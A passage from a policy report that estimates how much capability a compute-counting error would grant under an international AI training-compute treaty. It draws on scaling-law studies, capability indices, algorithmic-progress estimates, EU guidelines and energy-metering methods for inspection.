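A 0.17 percent fall in loss should worry a government only if it changes what the model can do. Hoffmann and colleagues provide one way to connect loss to ability. They trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. By their formula, a run that divided its compute well between parameters and text could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute, so Chinchilla's advantage was equivalent to nearly two doublings of compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

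That comes to about 4 points per doubling, or half a point for a 10 percent excess. The figure is rough because it comes from one pair of models that also differed in some technical settings. It is also an average, and results varied widely by subject. Chinchilla scored almost 18 points higher than Gopher in conceptual physics and 5 points lower in college mathematics.

Researchers disagree about whether sudden leaps in ability, such as GPT-3's in arithmetic, are real. Some attribute them to scoring. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, so steady improvement in the underlying skill can produce a sharp rise in the score. For example, if a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds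 82 percent of the time.

Experiments outside ordinary language models give this explanation some support. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined AI agents that learn by trial and error. Their average reward rose unevenly with compute, but their Elo score, a rating also used for chess players, rose by a steady amount with each doubling of compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess. Puzzle scores improved predictably, even though a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. The models' ranking by loss on human games almost matched their ranking by puzzle score after further training, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99.

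On the other side, Shen and colleagues cite work in which models suddenly learned to solve some problems during training and failed outright at others. Even if a leap comes entirely from how the test is scored, it may still matter for security. A cyberattack that needs 20 steps fails if any step fails, so the all-or-nothing test is the realistic one.

If the error rate per step falls by a tenth with each doubling of compute, as the part of the loss above the floor does, a doubling adds at most about 4 percentage points to the success rate on the 20-step task, and a 10 percent excess adds about half a point. Errors on a particular skill may fall much faster. If they halve with each doubling, a doubling can add about 25 points, a 30 percent excess about 10, and a 10 percent excess between 3 and 4. So a leap that looks vertical on a chart covering a millionfold range of compute can still be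 gradual over a range of 10 percent. This calculation does not rule out a sudden change in the underlying skill itself.

### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The results are usually test scores, which are easier to interpret than loss.

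Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000, which directly tests the effect of doubling compute. The ceiling depended on the method, though. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a state using a method with a lower ceiling could not make up that difference by adding compute.

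The best figures for the gain per doubling of compute come from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, once on mathematics problems and once on a mixture of mathematics and coding, then tested both versions on five benchmarks. Over the range they fitted, a straight line against the logarithm of GPU-hours described the scores about as well as the S-curve. The slopes work out at between 0.9 points per doubling, on a coding test, and 6.6, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students.

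At those rates, 10 percent more compute adds between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and 30 percent more adds between 0.3 and 2.5. All ten slopes are shallower than the 10 points per doubling in the earlier example. If the parties would worry about a gap of 5 points, they could tolerate a 69 percent error even at the steepest slope.

The gain also depends on how far training has already gone. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the steepest case, on which doubling compute from the midpoint of about 830 GPU-hours adds 8 points, but doubling from four times that level adds only 2. When they extended training to nearly twice the fitted compute, the model trained on both subjects leveled off on several tests, while the one trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable than those for mathematics. The benefit also did not spread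 to every skill. Mathematics training raised one mathematics test score from 75.5 to 87.4 percent but lowered a tool-use score from 30.9 to 22.7.

A treaty also has to decide whether to count compute used after pretraining. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave it out, partly because it was usually about 1 percent of pretraining compute, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew. They also reported that work after pretraining could improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times. Leaving out that 1 percent could therefore have mattered more than a 10 percent error in counting the rest.

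Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has been growing. According to Khatri and colleagues, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 reasoning models. Shen and colleagues varied the compute for both stages in their chess models and estimated which split of a fixed total gave the best score. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent to 28 percent as the total grew. If full-size language models followed the same pattern, a treaty that counted only pretraining would miss compute equal to 25 to 39 percent of the declared figure, even with perfect measurement.

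The MIRI draft sets separate limits for training and post-training, which creates a different problem. The post-training limit is a tenth of the training limit, so a 10 percent error in counting training compute is as large as the entire post-training allowance. A state that could hide that much compute and use it for reinforcement learning would have double the permitted amount for post-training, whereas the same compute would add only a seventh of a doubling to training. The post-training limit therefore needs its own tolerance, and inspectors have to be able to tell which stage a chip was used for.

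### Compute spent on each answer

A finished model can also do better if it uses more compute on each question, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in compute at this stage often helps as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute. As a rule of thumb, he treats it as equivalent to about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). By that rule, a state could match a rival with 10 percent more training compute by using 15 percent more compute on each answer. To match a rival with twice the training compute, it would have to use 2.7 times as much on each answer.

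To measure the effect of repeated attempts, Cheng and colleagues had their models answer each problem 1,024 times and recorded the share of problems solved at least once within a given number of attempts. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved 16 percent of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt, 51 percent with 16 attempts and 90 percent with 1,024. The table compares the average gain from doubling the number of attempts with the gain from doubling reinforcement learning on the same tests.

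| Test | Points per doubling of reinforcement learning, mathematics only | Points per doubling of reinforcement learning, mathematics and coding | Points per doubling of attempts, without reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

The last column is an upper limit on what extra attempts could achieve, because someone still has to recognize the correct answer. That is easy if a program can test the answer, as with much computer code, and hard for a political strategy or a business plan. Training compute and compute spent on extra attempts can also replace each other. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model solved 33 percent of the AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt, about the same as the 32 percent that the version without this training solved within four attempts.

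Ord argues that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much compute on each answer. Even a precise count of training compute would not reveal this difference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, a revoked American executive order and a British code of practice, and found that none imposes obligations on the compute used to run a model.

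For a few important questions, the extra compute is also tiny compared with a training run. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a 41-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^13 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Using ten thousand times as much compute on a question would take 8 × 10^17 operations, or about 14 minutes on one H100 at its rated speed. That is less than a millionth of the training limit, so no realistic data-center meter would detect it.

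Ord noted that many methods of using extra compute reach a plateau, and that an older model given 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. But he expected the plateaus to come at higher levels of compute over time, and pointed out that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The technique is also hard to apply widely, because if every answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

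Two equal rivals can both use more compute per answer, so this does not necessarily put either ahead. It is a bigger problem for a cap meant to keep every model below a dangerous level. On Ord's range, a model trained at the MIRI limit could close the fourfold gap to DeepSeek-R1 by using between 4 and 16 times as much compute per answer as R1 does. That would use up the whole guard band without breaking the training cap. A cap on chips or on a state's total compute would at least count these operations, though it would not show how many went into a single hard problem.

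### From laboratory runs to a treaty

When Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute budget in advance, the largest budget they used was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The MIRI limit is more than 300 times higher, and the earlier example of a yearly cap, 10^26 FLOP, is 30,000 times higher. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction at large scale on only one new model, Chinchilla, at around 6 × 10^23 FLOP. They also noticed that their curve for the best model size bends at high compute, and warned that they might still be overestimating that size.

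The experiments also used compute budgets too far apart to show what happens within a 10 percent excess. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets spanning a factor of 500, so neighboring budgets were typically about a factor of two apart. Shen and colleagues spaced theirs about as widely. The figures for 10 and 30 percent come from a smooth curve drawn between these budgets, so they would not show a sudden change there. Reinforcement learning allows more closely spaced measurements, because researchers can test a model repeatedly as it trains. Khatri and colleagues tested theirs every 100 steps in a run of 7,400 steps, but on mathematics problems and with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

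Keeping the method fixed isolates the effect of compute, but it also means these curves leave out a possible gain from hidden chips. A real violator could use them to try out new methods, then apply the best of those methods in a run that stays within the cap.

Mathematics scores and prediction loss do not measure how dangerous a model is. Hoffmann and colleagues did check one kind of harm by scoring the toxicity of 25,000 text samples from Chinchilla and comparing them with Gopher's. Chinchilla averaged 0.087 and Gopher 0.081, a difference they considered negligible, even though Chinchilla was the better model on almost every other test. The ability to attack computer networks or automate AI research may depend on compute much more strongly than offensive language does, but mathematics scores and prediction loss do not show how strongly.

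## Comparisons of released models: capability gained per doubling

AI companies have released many models trained on far more compute than the scaling experiments used. Dividing the yearly rise in these models' capability by the yearly growth in their training compute gives another estimate of *k*, at a scale closer to the one a treaty would cover. But companies also improved their algorithms and data over the same years, so this estimate counts gains from those improvements as gains from compute.

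### Two measures of progress

A single test is a poor guide to progress over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and tests on one scale. Each model has a capability *c*, and each test has a difficulty *d* and a steepness *a*. The predicted score is

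score = σ(*a*(*c* − *d*)),

where σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. They fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then.

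The second measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating success rate to task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each put the recent doubling time at about four months.

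The longest horizons are hard to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take a person eight hours or more, and measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### From yearly progress to a value for *k*

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the compute behind the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. If compute explains all 15 points of yearly progress on the index, each doubling adds about 6.5 points. If better algorithms also add a threefold gain each year, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 3.9 doublings, and each doubling adds about 3.8 points. Using 14 points a year instead of 15 lowers the two figures to 6.0 and 3.6.

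With *k* between 3.8 and 6.5, exceeding a cap by 10 percent adds 0.5 to 0.9 points, and exceeding it by 30 percent adds 1.5 to 2.4 points.

The same division works for time horizons. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times a year. If compute explains all of that growth, each doubling of compute brings 1.3 doublings of the horizon, making it 2.4 times as long. If a threefold algorithmic gain explains part of the growth, doubling compute makes the horizon 1.7 times as long. A 10 percent excess in compute therefore lengthens the horizon by 8 to 13 percent, and a 30 percent excess by 22 to 40 percent.

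A 10 percent excess in compute looks negligible on the index, where it raises a model's score from 160 to between 160.5 and 160.9. It lengthens a 10-hour time horizon to about 11 hours. Doubling compute would raise the 160-point score to between 164 and 167, and the 10-hour horizon to between 17 and 24 hours, which is longer than METR can measure reliably.

The two results describe the same gain. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When their scores are converted to ECI points, each extra point corresponds to a horizon about 17 percent longer. The index has no natural zero, since the test data would fit equally well if every score were 100 points lower, so it is meaningless to call 0.9 points "half a percent" of 160.

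A government can therefore state *D* on either scale, provided it converts correctly. At the current pace, 5 points equals one doubling of the horizon, or four months of progress. If that is the smallest advantage the parties would worry about, they could tolerate an error of 71 percent with *k* at 6.5, or 147 percent with *k* at 3.8.

### Gaps between rival models

In Epoch's table from early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7. Ten percent more compute would raise a model's score by about the 0.8 points that separate them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, about 5 points below Fable 5. Ten percent more compute would close only a tenth to a sixth of that gap, while doubling the compute would close at least three quarters of it.

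The table also shows how large an ordinary advance is. Between August 2025 and June 2026, companies beat the previous record seven times, by an average of 1.8 points. A 30 percent excess in compute is equivalent to about one such advance, and a doubling is equivalent to between two and four.

All these gaps are uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is too wide to establish that it is better than GPT-5.5 Pro. METR's results are less certain still. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, a larger change than a 10 percent excess of compute would produce.

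It would be odd for a government to treat a gap as a threat when the best public tests cannot detect it, which is a reason to set *D* at a few points or more. The argument isn't conclusive, because a small advantage may still matter in use and may grow if AI systems speed up AI research.

### Why simple division overstates the effect of compute

The figure of 6.5 points per doubling is probably too high. The tmychow newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's, which is 3.3 doublings. On Epoch's index, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.2. That is 3.4 points per doubling if the whole gain came from compute, and less if OpenAI's algorithms improved in the two years between the models. Even with GPT-4 at the bottom of its 90 percent interval and GPT-4.5 at the top of its own, the figure would be 5.6.

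The trend before April 2024 gives a similar number. The best score rose by about 8 points a year, so if compute was already growing fivefold a year, a doubling was worth at most 3.4 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the later acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. The fivefold growth describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models.

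Calculating the gain per doubling from the compute that the best models actually used gives absurd results. OpenAI's o3 scores 21 points more than GPT-4 and used less than three times the compute, which would make each doubling worth more than 13 points. GPT-5 scores 12 points more than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute, so judging by that pair alone, more compute would make models worse.

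Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's result to the return on post-training. With new methods in 2024, tripling post-training compute, then a small share of the total, improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI also ran more experiments.

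A compute-counting error of 10 percent is much more dangerous if a violator uses it for a new stage of training that honest states have not adopted. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training the base model of DeepSeek-V3. R1 scores 139.7 on the index and V3 scores 133.1. The 6.6-point gain equals more than five months of progress at the frontier, though part of it comes from the longer reasoning in R1's answers. For the related R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took less than 4 percent of the compute used in pretraining. At 3 points per doubling, a developer would need 4.6 times the compute to get the same gain by enlarging the whole training run. The violator's advantage shrinks as everyone adopts the new stage and uses more compute for it.

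### How fast algorithms improve

The faster algorithms improve, the less of each year's progress comes from compute, and the lower *k* must be. The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derived a similar rate, 3.5-fold a year, from METR's time horizons.

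Other estimates are higher. Using capability scores from many tests, Ho and colleagues put the gain at sixfold in 2025, with results from 1 to 50 depending on which models they used to separate compute from algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls 60-fold. The paper forecasts about 20-fold over the next year.

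The table applies each estimate to progress of 15 ECI points a year, horizons that double every four months and fivefold growth in compute.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | ECI points per doubling of compute | ECI points from 10% more | ECI points from 30% more | Longer horizon from 10% more | Horizon with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 13% | 2.4 times |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8% | 1.7 times |
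| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 6% | 1.5 times |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 5% | 1.4 times |
| 20-fold (MIRI, expected) | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4% | 1.4 times |
| 60-fold (MIRI, highest) | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4% | 1.3 times |

The estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold, a factor of 20, but the resulting values of *k* differ only by a factor of about two, because *k* depends on the logarithm of the algorithmic gain. A treaty's drafters can therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

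They should still be wary of the bottom rows. The MIRI estimate measures catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Developers can catch up with very little compute by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. A state trying to overtake everyone else has no stronger model to copy, so its algorithms advance more slowly than the catch-up figures suggest, and extra compute is worth more to it.

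The true rate might even be below threefold. Epoch AI's post concedes that one of its author's own papers wrongly assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. A very low rate would push *k* back towards 6.5, although the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 would then be hard to explain.

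New algorithms may also change *k*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer ways of building language models at different amounts of compute. Epoch AI reports that the transformer, the design behind today's models, was 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An innovation like this makes each doubling of compute more valuable. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the MIRI limit, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds in large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that the benefit of some techniques depends heavily on scale, while others help at any size. If another innovation like the transformer appeared after a treaty came into force, a tolerance based on the old *k* would be too generous.

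### Families of models with one recipe

Some companies release several sizes of one model, all trained in the same way, and comparing these removes most of the confounding. Ho and colleagues compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama and found that capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. One of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so doubling compute adds 2.8 ECI points on average. The estimates for the three generations range from 2.0 to 3.3 points.

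The gain per doubling varies more in Epoch's more recent scores. Going from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to the 70-billion version takes about ten times the compute and adds 15.2 points, or 4.6 per doubling. For Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters adds 13.6 points over 5.7 doublings, or 2.4 per doubling. Most of that gain comes by 70 billion parameters, with an average of 3.2 points per doubling up to that size and 1.4 after it.

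The flattening may partly reflect how Meta trained the models. Whitfill and colleagues note that all sizes of Llama 3.1 were trained on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter and the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues also trust their Llama 3.1 slope less than the other two, though they found no clear reason to drop it.

A *k* of about 3 points per doubling fits most of this evidence. A 10 percent excess would then add 0.4 points, a 30 percent excess 1.1, and twice the cap 3. Cautious drafters could use the Llama 2 figure of 4.6, which raises these to 0.6, 1.7 and 4.6. If the parties set *D* at 1 point, they could tolerate an error of 26 percent with the central value of *k* and 16 percent with the cautious one. If they set it at 5 points, a state could use slightly more than twice the cap even with the cautious value.

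### Time horizons when compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues made a similar comparison for time horizons with the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the logarithm of its training compute and fitted one slope to 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. The slope was about 0.454, so each extra percent of compute lengthens the horizon by a little less than half a percent. At that rate, a 10 percent excess lengthens the horizon by 4.4 percent, a 30 percent excess by 13 percent, and a doubling of compute by 37 percent.

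These gains are smaller than those in the first two rows of the table, partly because the table assumes the recent pace of one doubling every four months. At the older pace of one every seven months, fivefold compute growth and threefold algorithmic progress would give a slope of 0.44, close to the measured 0.454. If the measured slope still holds, the faster pace implies that algorithms now improve about 20-fold a year, in line with MIRI's expectation.

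A single slope explains 91 percent of the variation within model families, and 95 percent after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text. A curve that flattens at high compute explains 97 percent. But Whitfill and colleagues inferred the horizons of most models from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR normally does.

The paper mainly forecasts what happens if compute grows more slowly. In its model, algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, so if total research compute grows half as fast, horizons also grow half as fast. OpenAI projects that growth in its spending will slow from about 2028. Using that projection, the paper forecasts that models will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. The paper's model assumes that research labor, human or automated, does not limit progress, which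 rules out a runaway acceleration driven by automated researchers alone.

By the same reasoning, an error in a cap on total compute is more serious than one in a cap on a single training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A state that hides 10 percent of its total can therefore find better algorithms as well as enlarge its training runs. With the returns on research that Whitfill and colleagues quote, a lasting 10 percent excess would eventually lengthen horizons by 6 to 9 percent, instead of 4.4 percent. Twice the compute would make them 1.5 to 1.8 times as long. The lower figures apply if progress also depends on the number of researchers, and the higher ones if it depends on compute alone.

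### Predicting test scores from compute

Regressions on individual tests show how much of the variation in scores compute does not explain. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 models on six benchmarks. It drew on David Owen's 2024 work, which found that benchmark performance rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. It also used Owen's correction for models trained on more text than is efficient. The correction counts each model at the lowest compute that would have reached the same loss.

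For the best models at each level of compute, two general measures of ability, an Elo rating based on users' votes and a combined benchmark score, were close to linear in the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.91). Release date fitted both measures about as well, so confounding is again a problem, because compute has risen over time.

Pimpale and colleagues' formulas fitted past data closely but did not give precise predictions when fitted to older models and tested on newer ones. Predicting the best models' benchmark scores directly from compute gave a typical error of 12 percentage points. Using compute to predict the combined score first, and then the benchmark scores from that, reduced the error to 10.5 points. The same two-step method had an error of 8 points when it used release date instead of compute. In the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, a doubling of compute added about 4 points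 on an exam test, so an error of 12 points is as large as the effect of three doublings.

Inspectors could not rely on tests of finished models to catch excess compute that their counts had missed. At 3 ECI points per doubling, even training with twice the permitted compute would raise a model's score by about as much as the score's uncertainty. Tracking the overall trend in capabilities wouldn't help much either. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a sudden doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the cases without one.

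Better data would narrow the estimate of *k*. When Pimpale and colleagues then forecast AI agents' performance in software engineering and hacking, they dropped compute as an input because most companies no longer publish it for their best models. A treaty that required states to declare the compute of each large run would supply those figures, and the parties could then re-estimate *k* from new models and adjust the tolerance.

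## Measurement studies: how accurately declared compute can be checked

A treaty that requires developers to declare the compute used in each large run must also specify how to count it. Developers can calculate it from the model's design or from the hours their chips ran.

### Two ways to count a training run

Counting compute from a model's design relies on the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate compute under the EU's AI Act, and an annex works through eight small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

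This formula leaves out most of the attention calculation, which is too large to ignore when texts are long. The omitted part adds about a sixth to the count when the text's length in tokens equals the width of the model's layers, according to the formulas in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. The Commission treats this part as negligible for typical large models.

The other method multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilization. For an image-generating model that took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, the Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and gets about 10^23 FLOP. The method's weak point is utilization, which can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the workload, hardware and software, according to Baker and colleagues.

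The Commission doesn't count any of its examples both ways, but one of them suggests that the two methods can give very different totals. A language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, which at 50 percent utilization comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The parameter formula gives only a third of that if the model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the highest figure in the annex. Matching the chip-hour estimate would take about 108 trillion tokens. The chips may have run far below 50 percent of their peak speed, or the hours may have included other work. A developer who had measured utilization could remove much of the discrepancy, but an outsider who guessed it could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

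Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, also compare the two methods. They say compute is hard to count for complex architectures, and they call for standard methods.

### The European Union's 30 percent margin

The European Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method, provided that in their best judgment the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission explains that precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

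A developer who reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25, could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 and still be within the 30 percent margin. That does not make 30 percent a safe tolerance for a treaty, because the EU margin covers honest mistakes, the developer judges whether an estimate falls within it, and crossing the threshold brings duties rather than a ban. The margin is also looser than it looks. If 95 percent of estimates fell within 30 percent of the truth, their standard error would be about 13 percent, and inspectors using them could reliably detect only an excess of 55 percent or more.

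The rules about what to count may matter more than the margin. In principle, developers must include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. But the Commission leaves out several large items:

- experiments that improve a model only through what the staff learn from them
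- the training of a larger model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
- evaluations and other diagnostic tests
- recomputation of activations.

Experiments can take most of a developer's compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, so a developer can follow the guidelines exactly and still report only a small part of the compute behind a model. These exclusions make sense for a rule about individual models, but a treaty that capped a state's total compute could not adopt them.

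The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. That avoids arguments about how many 8-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation.

### What inspectors can add up

A developer can look up its own utilization, but an inspector has to infer it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check whether declared work accounts for all the computing a site did.

One method is to count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible. Inspectors divide the declared operations by the chip's peak speed and by the best utilization they consider achievable, which gives the chip-hours the work should have needed. In the earlier example of a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilization took 561,000 chip-hours. If inspectors think a good engineer could reach 50 percent, the run accounts for only 449,000 of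 them. The other 112,000 look suspicious even if the operator is honest and has slower software. If inspectors assume too low a utilization, an operator could hide extra operations. To meet a tolerance of 10 percent, they would have to distinguish a utilization of 40 percent from one of 44. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilization from similar workloads or from theoretical models of the chip, but expect significant error bars to remain.

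Inspectors could also look for hours in which the chips' power draw does not match the declared type of work. This would expose training that an operator labeled as idle time or as answering users' queries. The method does not reveal how many operations the chips performed during hours the operator correctly declared as training.

The remaining option is to estimate operations directly from energy use. It appears to be the only one of the three for which anyone has measured the error in the amount of compute.

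### Why energy does not fix an operation count

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter reading should put an upper limit on how many operations a chip could have performed. Kimpson and colleagues tested how tight that limit is on Nvidia's A100. They measured one chip at a time as it multiplied large tables of numbers in five number formats, with six kinds of data and two memory layouts.

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch, and wider number formats switch more circuitry. Kimpson and colleagues found that changing the format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Changing the values being multiplied altered it by a factor of 1.9, because the values determine how many circuits change state. Changing where the chip kept the data altered it by only 4 percent, though they expect a larger effect in work limited by memory speed. Energy per operation also rises with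 the square of the supply voltage. They could not vary the voltage on their system, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 from published figures.

Across all the combinations measured, energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A kilowatt-hour could therefore correspond to between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 operations. A better meter would not narrow this range, because it comes from real differences in energy per operation rather than measurement noise.

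If inspectors can confirm by some other means that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range for that work narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, which is still a factor of two. Kimpson and colleagues convert the remaining uncertainty into a bound, *β*, which is the largest amount of hidden work consistent with the meter's readings. They express it as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format.

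Two limits determine *β*. The first comes from energy. Let *h* be the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity. The hidden work that the energy reading leaves possible is at most

*sh* + *b*,

where *s* reflects the uncertain energy cost of the declared work and *b* the uncertain overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws. Both are measured against the cheapest possible hidden operation, at 0.51 picojoules. With a checked number format, *s* is (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, or about 2.1, and *b* is about 0.26. The more declared work there is, the more energy remains uncertain.

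The second limit comes from time. Hidden work has to fit into the capacity that the declared work leaves free, so it is at most

*γ*(1 − *h*).

Here *γ* is 2 because an A100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The bound is the smaller of the two limits. It peaks where they meet and falls to zero on a fully occupied machine.

### How much the meter leaves open

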